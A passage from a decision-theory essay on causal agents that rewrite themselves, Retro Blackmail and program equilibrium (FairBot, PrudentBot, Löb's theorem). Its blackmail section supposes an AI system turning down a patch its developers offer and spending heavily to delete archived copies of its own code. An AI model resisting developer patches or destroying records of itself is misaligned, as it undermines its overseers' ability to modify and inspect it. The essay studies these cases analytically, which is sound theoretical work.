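This is the ordinary causal rule applied to programs instead of acts, using the agent's probabilities at the time of the rewrite. A forecast made by someone who later reads the new program is an effect of the rewrite, so it varies with m. The agent treats a forecast based on information from before the rewrite as fixed. The program it chooses will therefore follow, in every later situation, the plan that looked causally best at the time of the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein add that the successor will always judge its acts from the standpoint of that moment.

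Arbital illustrates the rule with a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and faces Newcomb's problem at 9. If the predictor scans the agent at 8, it will scan whatever program the agent has installed, so the contents of the opaque box depend causally on the rewrite. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a successor that takes one box will average $990,000 and one that takes both will average $11,000, so the agent wants its successor to take one box.

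Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent at 6. The agent can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, so it wants its successor to take both boxes, which it expects to yield $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

The predictor can know as much about the agent's eventual choice from a scan at 6 a.m. as from one at 8. From the 6 a.m. scan it can work out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7, which program it will install, and what that program will do at 9. It expects the successor to take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty. The successor averages $979,000 less than it would have if the predictor had waited until 8 to scan.

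The successor likewise cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7 but defects against one made before 7, even though the earlier clone rewrites itself at 7 in exactly the same way.

Supporters of logical decision theory call this program Son-of-CDT. Arbital summarizes it as using logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7 a.m. and causal decision theory for those formed before. The clock time is shorthand for causal order. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation. It would therefore defect against a copy made at 6 a.m., even if the copy didn't play its game for another ten years, because the rewrite had no causal effect on the copy's move.

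The page calls the writing of the successor's code "a special moment of magical significance", and any programs that the successor writes will also treat that moment as special. Suppose the successor builds an assistant at noon, and a predictor forecasts the assistant's choice from an 8 a.m. scan of the successor. The assistant will take one box, because the scan came after 7 a.m., when the successor's code was written. If a causal agent had built the assistant at noon, the assistant would take both boxes, because the scan came before noon.

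The rewrite protects the agent against anyone who studies it afterwards. A blackmailer who steals the new code finds that the program won't send him $100 million. The driver in the desert sees that the traveller will pay, and the seller in Adversarial Offer finds that the agent won't spend its dollar. But the rewrite may not protect the agent against someone who uses information from before it, which Soares and Fallenstein exploit in a second blackmail case, Retro Blackmail.

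### Whether the agent would install logical decision theory

Some people doubt that a causal agent would stop at this halfway theory. A causal agent that wants only to produce paperclips will hand control to whichever successor it expects to cause the most paperclips. Logical agents do better against predictors, no matter how early the predictors got their information, so one might expect the agent to choose a successor that fully follows logical decision theory.

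The derivation gives a different answer because the agent is still reasoning causally when it chooses. A logical successor and Son-of-CDT behave differently only towards predictors who got their information before 7. The agent at 7 thinks a logical successor would leave $1,000 behind with each of these predictors and get nothing for it. If it expects ten such encounters, it values a logical successor at $10,000 less than Son-of-CDT.

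The agent may know that others who installed logical successors at 7 usually found the million, even when the predictor had scanned them at 6. It regards their wealth as Rachel regards Irene's. The predictor filled the box because it foresaw what they would install, but installing it didn't put the money there. An agent persuaded by their example to do the same would have given up causal reasoning before it rewrote anything.

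If the agent were sure it would never meet a predictor with earlier information, it would consider the two successors equally good and might choose the logical one because it is simpler. Son-of-CDT has to track how everyone who predicts it got their information. If this took enough resources, the agent might accept occasionally losing $1,000 to avoid it. But the agent would be doing this to save resources, and it would still see no benefit in one-boxing against the 6 a.m. scan.

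A comment on *can you control the past*, an online essay, describes Alice and Bob, two firm believers in causal decision theory who have just heard about Newcomb's problem. Alice suggests that they commit to one-boxing now, in case they ever face it. Bob doesn't object but thinks they are very unlikely to meet that exact problem, so they move towards more general commitments. A reply points out that they would end up with Son-of-CDT, and would take one box only if the predictor had studied them after they came up with their new theory.

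Bob's remark matters because the value of a rewrite depends on which problems the agent expects to face. If rewriting itself costs $100 and would gain it $979,000 in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent should do so if it thinks it has more than about a 1 in 9,800 chance of facing that problem. If it expects only ordinary choices, it has no reason to rewrite itself.

The program a causal agent installs also depends on what it expects to meet. Arbital says the agent needn't know in advance which Newcomb-like problems its successor will face. This is right if other parties care only about what the successor does or would do. But if the agent expected to meet someone who pays a large enough fortune to any program that picks the first option in alphabetical order, it would install that rule. Schwarz similarly argues that an engineer would be wise not to build a functional agent if someone is out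 to punish such agents by offering them only bad options and worse ones. A causal agent that can rewrite its code is in the engineer's position. So the mixture of logical and causal reasoning that Arbital describes is the successor for one broad kind of environment, and a causal agent with unusual expectations could install almost any program.

### Policy-CDT

A causal agent can repair itself only if it gets the chance in time. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) includes a Newcomb's problem in which the agent can sign a contract to take one box, and a causal agent signs only if the offer comes before the prediction. Binding itself usually requires some sacrifice as well. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that the causal traveller in the desert has to accept a penalty just to have fewer options, whereas a functional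 agent makes the choice it would like to have committed to, without a penalty or an opportunity to commit.

The online post *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal?* proposes that an agent should always do what a causal agent would have wished to commit to, if it had thought about the situation earlier and could have committed without giving anything up. Theories of this kind are sometimes called policy-CDT. They accept the causal view of what depends on what, but use it to evaluate policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends a detailed version, arguing that causal decision theory has the right notion of dependence but gives the wrong advice when predictors or simulations are involved.

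Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy can't put an agent at a disadvantage, because one available policy is to do whatever looks best at the time in each situation. An agent that can only act that way can't always imitate the best policy.

Yet evaluating policies is not enough to change a causal agent's behaviour. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* proves that an agent gets the same advice whether it considers the causal effects of its next act or of its whole policy from now on. MacDermott and colleagues explain that, to act as it would have committed to act, the agent must choose a policy and also stop conditioning on what it has observed. If the traveller compares policies given that he is already in the city, keeping the money is still better. Paying is better only if he compares them as things stood in the desert, before the driver looked at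 his face.

This raises the question of how far back the agent should go. If it follows the plan it would have made at its first decision, its choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on whether it had to decide about a peppermint before the predictor's scan, which is hard to believe.

The commitment could instead date from the agent's creation, but a predictor might have made its forecast before then, for example by studying the agent's parents or its designer's plans. The agent would take both boxes against that predictor, but only one box if the forecast came a day later, after the agent was created. *Why isn’t the following decision theory optimal?* observes that if the time of commitment moves all the way back, the rule sounds like an informal version of updateless decision theory. The rule then gives the answers that logical decision theorists want, but a causal theorist has little reason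 to accept it, because the agent would be following a commitment it could never have made, from a time before it existed or could cause anything.

Barnett recognises that the theory needs an account of where in time a policy is located. Barnett also defends having agents disregard some observations, because an agent that needs to give reliable assurances is better off if reaching the city doesn't change its mind.

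A causal agent can get some of the same results without choosing a starting point. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers agents that are unsure which instance of themselves they are. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact copy of the agent. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and cares only about how much money the original ends up with. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. By purely causal reasoning, one-boxing is therefore better by an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

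The paper proves a more general result for problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy follows that policy, as an exact copy would. Given a suitable way of assigning probabilities to being each instance, a causal agent following the policy that is best in advance never has a reason to depart from it. But many predictors don't run copies, and a copy that cares only about its own winnings has no reason to fill the box for someone else. Uncertainty about which instance it is doesn't help the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy either, since it gets one more point by defecting whichever player it is.

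### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

A causal theorist can accept that a causal agent would rewrite itself without taking this as a criticism of the theory. On this view, as Arbital describes it, how it is rational to act now is a separate question from which program it is rational to want one's future self to run, and the two have different answers. Logical decision theorists, many of whom come from computer science, find this implausible. Arbital gives their objection as "no sufficiently advanced AI would use that decision theory for longer than 500 milliseconds."

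Following a decision rule can lead an agent to replace that rule even when the rule is not at fault. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) gives the example of someone who has seen a coin land heads but knows she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would like her future self to follow the rule "always bet on heads", but only to make up for her memory. Her usual rule would also not be at fault if she wanted to replace it because she expected her values to change or expected to stop following it. None of these reasons applies to Soares and Fallenstein's agent at step 1, which will have the same preferences at step 3, will have forgotten nothing and will reason exactly as causal decision theory prescribes.

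Meacham mainly argues against another excuse. In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this doesn't show any defect in their rationality. Meacham turns this into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory gives counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

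In Satan's Apple, an example with no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece determines whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she does better by accepting each one, whatever she does about the rest. She accepts them all and ends up at −9, though refusing them all would have left her at 0. If she could bind herself in advance, she would accept, say, the first hundred pieces and then stop.

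Another of Meacham's cases does have a predictor, Death, who wrote down weeks in advance the city where he expects to find a certain man. The man will die if he goes there. He is in the desert, an hour from both Damascus and Aleppo, and in five hours jackals will come out and eat anyone who is not in a city. If he is a causal agent, then whenever he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders for four unpleasant hours, then hurries to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city at the start and spend the extra time in a tavern.

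The Binding Principle would excuse causal decision theory in both cases, but Meacham shows that it would help evidential decision theory more. When one-boxers ask why causal agents aren't rich, causal theorists reply with problems in which evidential agents also do badly, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and the bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox. An evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to one-boxing before it saw the boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before it heard the prediction, so under the principle neither case would count against evidential decision theory. A causal agent that could bind itself would still take both boxes if the predictor had made its prediction before the agent was born. Causal theorists who use this excuse therefore give up two of their best replies and still have to explain why causal agents do worse in Newcomb's problem.

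Meacham thinks defenders of causal decision theory should give up this defense anyway. Death's victim would have a 50% chance of surviving if he could choose his city by flipping a coin that Death couldn't predict, but this has no bearing on what he should do without one. Similarly, an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem. If following a theory leads Eve to disaster when she can't bind herself, the theory can't be defended by saying that she would have been fine in some other situation.

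The excuse fails because Meacham describes a theory, which he calls committal decision theory, that can save Eve without giving her the power to bind herself. Let S be a strategy that covers every decision the agent might face, c the agent's initial probabilities, u its initial values, and w a way the world could be. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total Σ c(w, S) × u(w), where c(w, S) is the initial probability of w given S in the evidential version, or the initial probability that S would bring about w in the causal one. It then takes the action that strategy prescribes for its current decision. Eve needs no willpower or earlier promise to do this. She works out that the best strategies involve accepting a finite number of pieces, and she stops when she reaches the number in her strategy.

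The causal version is a form of policy-CDT and has the same difficulty about where to begin. Meacham says the initial probabilities could be the first ones the agent ever had, the ones it ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal person in its situation. If they are the first ones the agent ever had, an agent following the causal version presumably still takes both boxes when the prediction was made before its birth.

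Meacham admits that committal decision theory has odd results too. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she believes she won't follow the rest of the strategy. Meacham also accepts that causal decision theory might still be the best theory overall. He insists only that what happens to agents who can't bind themselves should count against it.

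His argument is convincing for agents like Eve. A program that can rewrite itself is in a better position, because it can bind itself and will do so. But it can do this only once it exists and someone has given it the chance, and by then a predictor may already have the information it needs to predict the program.

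## Whether the repair covers code copied before it was made

A causal agent that has rewritten itself is still vulnerable to people who predict its behavior from its old code. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a serious gap. They argue that anyone with the original code can put the agent into a Newcomb-like problem that began in its past, and that the agent won't protect itself against this even when it has the chance.

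### Retro Blackmail

Their example, Retro Blackmail, has the same virus and stakes as Counterfactual Blackmail. The virus does $150 million of damage to each side unless the AI system pays $100 million. This time the researcher, who is honest and risk-averse, has a copy of the system's original source code. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to rewrite itself, and both of them know this. The researcher therefore has to predict from the original code whether the system will rewrite itself and whether it will then pay.

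Suppose someone offers the system a free patch that would make it refuse all such demands. A system that would accept the patch would be safe, because the researcher would see this in the original code and not release the virus.

A causal agent turns the patch down. The researcher is studying a copy that the agent can't affect, so the agent treats his conclusion as fixed and compares its losses:

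| | Researcher expects refusal | Researcher expects payment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| Decline the patch | $0 | $100 million |

If the researcher expects the agent to refuse to pay, he won't release the virus, and the patch makes no difference. If he expects it to pay, he will release the virus, and the patch will raise the agent's loss by $50 million. The agent therefore declines the patch. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects his money.

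The agent may even pay to avoid the patch. If q is the probability it assigns to the researcher expecting payment, the patch costs it $50 million × q on average. An agent that knows how it reasons can consistently set q to 1, since its copy would decline the patch for the same reasons. Soares and Fallenstein note that it would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch. It would think this had saved it $1 million, but after also paying the researcher, it would be $149 million poorer.

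A logical agent accepts the patch. The researcher's forecast depends on what the original code does when it receives this offer. The agent is now running that code on the same offer, so the copy will make the same decision as the agent. Against a perfect predictor, only two outcomes in the table are possible. The agent accepts and loses nothing, or it declines and loses $100 million.

Choosing a whole policy in advance helps a causal agent in ordinary blackmail, but according to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that does this still pays in Retro Blackmail. It judges each policy by its effects, and no policy it adopts now can change the code the researcher already has.

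Some causal decision theorists accept this kind of result. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce consider it rational for an agent to give up causal reasoning for future problems while keeping it for problems already under way. On this view, the system is in much the same position as Rachel, and the patch can only make things worse. But the excuse Meacham examined, that an agent does badly only because it can't bind itself, doesn't apply here. The system declines a free opportunity to bind itself before anyone threatens it.

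### How good the prediction has to be

The researcher is a perfect predictor only to keep the example simple. The causal agent's reason for declining the patch doesn't depend on the researcher's accuracy, because the patch can't reduce the agent's losses for any value of q.

The researcher gains $100 million if the system pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so releasing the virus is profitable on average only if his prediction that it will pay has more than a 60% chance of being right. A risk-averse researcher would want better odds. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers predicting a system they know well with 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, he would make an average of 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $150 million = $75 million.

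His accuracy also determines whether systems that accept the patch do better. If he releases the virus against 90% of the systems that decline it, those systems lose $90 million on average. Systems that accept the patch lose less unless he mistakenly releases the virus against more than 60% of them. A causal theorist would object to comparing these averages, as in Newcomb's problem. Still, the calculation shows that moderate accuracy is enough, provided his forecasts correlate with whether a system would accept the patch. If he attacked every wealthy system, accepting the patch would be a mistake.

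If the predictor is perfect, the causal agent may accept the patch. Suppose the agent expects to accept and is certain that the researcher has foreseen this. It then believes there will be no virus, so the patch costs nothing and it has no reason to change its mind. Accepting is therefore stable, and Schwarz's version of causal decision theory, which favours the best stable state, seems to recommend it. But if the researcher wrongly releases the virus against even 1% of systems that would refuse, the patch has an expected cost of $500,000. Accepting is then no longer stable, and the agent declines.

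### What the forecast depends on

Which version of the code the researcher gets matters more than when he gets it. Soares and Fallenstein say the agent would decline the patch even if the offer came before the theft. Suppose its developers archive the original code on Monday, the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and the researcher steals the archive on Wednesday. Rewriting itself would not change the archive. If the agent expected him to steal the running program instead, it would make sure that program refused.

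*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes an extreme case, in which Newcomb's predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes during its life can affect that prediction. For a program, the equivalent of DNA might be its first version, or the design and training data from which someone could rebuild that version.

A causal agent would therefore care a great deal about old copies of its code. If the archive held the only copy and the agent could delete it before the theft, the researcher would have to work from the new code, under which the agent refuses to pay. That would save the agent $100 million, so it would spend almost that much to delete the archive.

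The researcher might also check the current code before he acts. Let k be the probability that he does, and suppose the agent is sure that he will expect payment if he doesn't. The patch saves the agent $100 million if he checks and costs it $50 million if he doesn't, so the agent accepts the patch when 100k > 50(1 − k), or k > 1/3.

The agent could make this more likely by installing the refusal and sending the researcher proof. A causal agent would do so if it expected him to read the proof before releasing the virus. The researcher dislikes risk, so he would like to check that the agent will still pay. But if the agent knows he is going to check, it will make sure that it refuses. He therefore does better if the agent knows he can't receive any message until the virus is out.

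A repaired agent may not know which version of its code a blackmailer has read. The researcher in Retro Blackmail is honest, but someone else could read the new code, see that it pays blackmailers who worked from the old code, and pretend to be one of them. If the agent expects enough such impostors, it has a causal reason to install a program that refuses to pay anyone.

### An agent that might be the copy

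Suppose the researcher makes his forecast by running the original code up to the point where it receives the offer. An agent considering the patch might then be the copy he is running, in which case accepting would cause him to leave the real system alone. By the same arithmetic as before, an agent that cares only about the real system's money accepts if it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of being the copy.

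The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can you control the past?* that this kind of uncertainty can't rescue causal decision theory in general. Besides the problems of selfish copies and of predictors that don't need a simulation, he points out that an agent can know which of the two it is, perhaps because it has a blue hat and its twin has a red one, while their choices remain closely correlated. The researcher in Retro Blackmail may not need to run a copy either, since he could read enough of the code to see that the system reasons causally and work out from that how it will respond.

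*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests a reply to the point about simulation. If being a particular agent only means behaving or functioning as it does, then perhaps an agent should think it might be the prediction itself, even if nobody is running a copy of it.

But the paper's methods work only when the prediction varies continuously with the probabilities in the agent's policy. If the system can randomise, this condition may fail for a researcher who releases the virus only when he is sure enough of payment, because a tiny change in the system's probability of paying could take him from doing nothing to releasing the virus. The paper proves that a causal agent would reject the best policy in at least one problem with this general kind of jump, however it assigns probabilities to being the copy, if it meets two modest conditions. The agent must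 give some probability to being an exact copy if one might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. The proof doesn't show that Retro Blackmail is such a problem, but it does mean uncertainty about being the copy is not a complete repair.

### Changes the researcher can't foresee

The original code may not determine what the system is like a month later, because the system may have learned something unexpected or its developers may have retrained it. If the researcher therefore thinks there is a 50% chance of refusal, releasing the virus would lose him $25 million on average, so he leaves the system alone.

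A causal agent wouldn't create this protection for itself after the theft. It would see a random chance of becoming a refuser as a chance of losing an extra $50 million, so it would pay to remove that chance. The researcher could foresee this too. Unpredictability therefore protects the agent reliably only if it comes from something the agent can't undo.

The developers might install the patch against the agent's wishes. If they tell the researcher in time and he believes them, he has no reason to release the virus. But if they keep it secret and he has no way to predict it, he releases the virus against a system that won't pay, and both sides lose $150 million.

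A logical decision theorist can agree that the secret patch was a mistake. The reason for accepting the patch was that the copy would accept it too, but the developers' secret decision has no counterpart in the copy. A refusal works if it is already in the code when someone copies it, if the researcher can predict that the system will add it later, or if he learns of it before acting.

### What follows from the theory and what is conjecture

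In Retro Blackmail, the causal rule leads the agent to refuse the patch, provided that its decision has no effect on the researcher's forecast and that it gives some probability to his expecting payment. The $49 million figure requires the stronger assumption that the agent is certain its copy would decline. Soares and Fallenstein say that this depends on how one draws the causal graph, the map of what affects what that the agent uses in its calculations. They also complain that causal decision theory doesn't explain how to draw one for a real machine, whose "action" is the work of many transistors.

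*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* lists several authors, including Wolfgang Spohn, who use something like the causal framework but put the agent's decision upstream of the prediction in the causal graph. An agent that used such a graph in Retro Blackmail would accept the patch. The objection to self-repair therefore applies to the usual kind of causal agent, which treats an earlier prediction as outside its influence.

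The general description of the successor, as a program that reasons logically about correlations formed after the rewrite and causally about earlier ones, has less support. Arbital introduces it with the words "in general we think". Neither Arbital nor Soares and Fallenstein gives a complete algorithm for the successor or proves how it would behave across a defined class of problems. Dividing correlations by date is also too simple when a blackmailer may have read either version of the code, because the best response then depends on how likely the blackmailer is to have read each one.

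A commenter on *can you control the past* describes the weakness as a gradual loss of values. As time passes, a causal agent cares about less of the world because its actions can affect less of it. Rewriting itself stops the loss but doesn't restore what it has already lost. If this is right, an agent that repairs itself early should lose less than one that waits, though even an immediate rewrite can't affect a forecast based on the original code.

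The logical alternative is also incomplete, because it has no general method for working out what depends on an algorithm's output. In Retro Blackmail, the dependence seems straightforward when the researcher runs an exact copy, but harder to work out when he skims the code and reasons about it in his own way. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the missing method as a technical difficulty, since people can already notice, to some extent, when others are predicting them and take it into account. The argument that causal self-repair leaves a gap is therefore stronger than the support for any particular way of closing it.

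### Who might hold early code

Soares and Fallenstein mention a system's programmers and a researcher who steals its code. Their argument suggests that other people could also hold early copies of current AI models. Developers often save versions of a model during training, so employees, contractors or a company that stores the files might have them. An intruder could take an old version from a poorly protected archive even if the current version was secure. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and the developer can't recall the copies. If an agent built from that model later repaired itself, all these people would still have a version from before the repair.

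Someone who holds an agent's early weights may not be able to predict the later agent from those weights alone. They might also need to know about its further training, its stored memories and the information it has received since. To exploit the agent, they would also need a credible threat that only payment could stop, and the agent would have to reason causally in that situation.

The patch is also less valuable when the blackmailer has less to lose. If the virus would cost him only $10 million, releasing it would be profitable on average at any chance of payment above about 9%. He could then act on a much weaker forecast, but he would also release the virus against many systems that were going to refuse.

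Published weights could also cause losses without any threat, since a repaired agent still defects against copies made before its repair.

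## Whether readable code lets causal agents make credible commitments

So far, readable code has mostly cost the causal agent money, because blackmailers and sellers can use it to predict what the agent will do. But it could also solve the traveller's problem in the desert. If the driver can read the program that will decide whether to pay her, she doesn't have to trust a promise. Game theorists have explored this idea since the 1980s and found that players can cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they act through programs that can read each other's code.

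Whether this helps a causal agent depends on whether it makes its choice before or after the other side reads its code.

### Choosing a program and choosing an act

Suppose two companies will play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each company submits a program on Monday. The programs read each other's code on Tuesday and make their moves on Wednesday.

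A causal agent runs the first company. It is sure that its rival has submitted a program that cooperates if it can determine from the other program's code that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. The agent's choice of program on Monday therefore helps cause the rival's move. Submitting a program that will cooperate earns the agent 2, and submitting one that will defect earns it 1, so causal decision theory recommends the cooperative program.

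Now suppose the agent submits nothing on Monday. The rival's program reads the agent's own code on Tuesday, and the agent chooses its move on Wednesday. By then the agent can no longer influence the rival's move, so it defects, as it would against a twin. The rival's program can predict this from the agent's code, so it defects too, and both companies get 1.

A logical agent would not need the separate program. On Wednesday it would ask what the rival would have found in its code if its algorithm produced "cooperate", and it would cooperate for the same reason it pays the driver.

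A causal agent might submit a cooperative program on Monday but keep the power to override it on Wednesday. If the rival is going to cooperate, overriding raises the agent's payoff from 2 to 3, so the agent would do it. A rival that can see the agent has this power will therefore defect.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that letting players inspect each other's programs doesn't always change the possible equilibrium outcomes. The outcomes stay the same if neither player randomises over programs and each can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. The paper gives the example of black-box testing, where someone who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs can't rule out that it behaves differently on others.

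A causal agent can make a credible commitment through readable code, but only if the reader sees the code that will run and the agent can't change it afterwards. The agent can also meet these conditions by rewriting itself before anyone copies it.

### A program that cooperates only with copies

The simplest program that makes such a commitment cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz (2004) proposed in *Program Equilibrium* that both players submit this program, which later writers call CliqueBot. In the 1980s, the economist R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had published programs that work the same way.

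If both players submit CliqueBot, the files match and each player gets 2. If only one does, the other player faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The programs follow a fixed instruction. As Filan (2026) points out in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, they don't calculate expected utility. They don't reason about their twins either, although the result can look like a causal version of cooperating with one's twin. The causal reasoning happens earlier, when a player who expects to face CliqueBot works out that submitting CliqueBot yields 2 and that nothing else yields more than 1.

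The arrangement is brittle because it depends on the exact text. Oesterheld told Filan in an interview that an extra space would break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate" would also break it, even though it means the same thing. Two people who wrote their programs separately would almost certainly defect against each other unless they had agreed on the wording.

A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that somebody would still have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation. They wanted a program that could work this out for itself.

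### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program can run its opponent's program and copy what it does, which works if the opponent doesn't do the same. If both programs do this, each run of one starts a new run of the other, so neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues replace the simulation with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can turn statements about what programs do into statements about numbers. If arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

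Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with that rule.

□P means that P has a proof. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if □P, then P", it can prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove "if □P, then P" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because any sensible system seems like it should be able to prove that implication for every P.

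Suppose two people have written FairBots independently. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so arithmetic proves "if □A, then B". For the same reason, it proves "if □B, then A".
2. Putting these together, arithmetic proves that if A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true.
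3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part from it.
4. Arithmetic therefore proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

None of these steps assumes that the programs cooperate. Step 4 is only a conditional claim, and Löb's theorem turns it into an unconditional one.

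The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves "if □P, then P", and we add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original system has no proof of P. The original system has no proof of P exactly when adding "P is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that the original system already proves P.

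Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that they cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, and that if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. The switch lowers the first player's payoff from 2 to 1.

FairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs than CliqueBot does, including FairBots written in other programming languages and even some that search for proofs in a different formal system. It also doesn't need unlimited time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only consider proofs up to a certain length. The two players can set different limits, as long as both are high enough.

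It matters which outcome the program tries to prove. Oesterheld points out that the logic treats "cooperate" and "defect" only as labels. A program could instead look for a proof that its opponent will defect, defect if it finds one, and otherwise cooperate. By the same six steps, two copies of this program prove that they will defect, and do, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* resolves an open problem by showing that when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

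### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a real fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody thinks a sick person should infect their friends in return.

An improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

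For its second test, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system, which is ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To show that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

A program of this general type needs some test involving a third party to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such a program looks only at proofs about how its opponents treat it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

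The table shows what the player on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A causal agent that chooses its move after the others have read its code is in the same position as DefectBot. It does well against opponents who ignore what they read and gets a payoff of 1 against everyone else.

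A causal agent that is choosing a program can do better. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance of facing FairBot, a 10% chance of facing CooperateBot and a 60% chance of facing DefectBot. Submitting DefectBot would earn it 1.2 on average, FairBot 1.4 and PrudentBot 1.5, so it submits PrudentBot for purely causal reasons.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best choice against every possible opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect anyone to meet such a program in practice, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes it.

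These results may be hard to apply in practice, because they assume that players exchange source code perfectly reliably and because the proof searches could take impossibly long. PrudentBot has a further difficulty when proofs have to be short, since it may have to prove that its opponent's search would fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same length limit as the search itself, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* attributes several unsettled match-ups to this uncertainty.

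### Simulating the opponent

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld shows how to make simulation work. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move, except that it copies the move from the simulation.

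Suppose two copies of this program play each other, and each run has a 10% chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise, the first copy simulates the second, which either cooperates outright or simulates the first, and so on. The chain eventually ends, after an average of ten runs, and it can end only when a program cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so the original program cooperates too. The same happens on the other side, so both players get 2.

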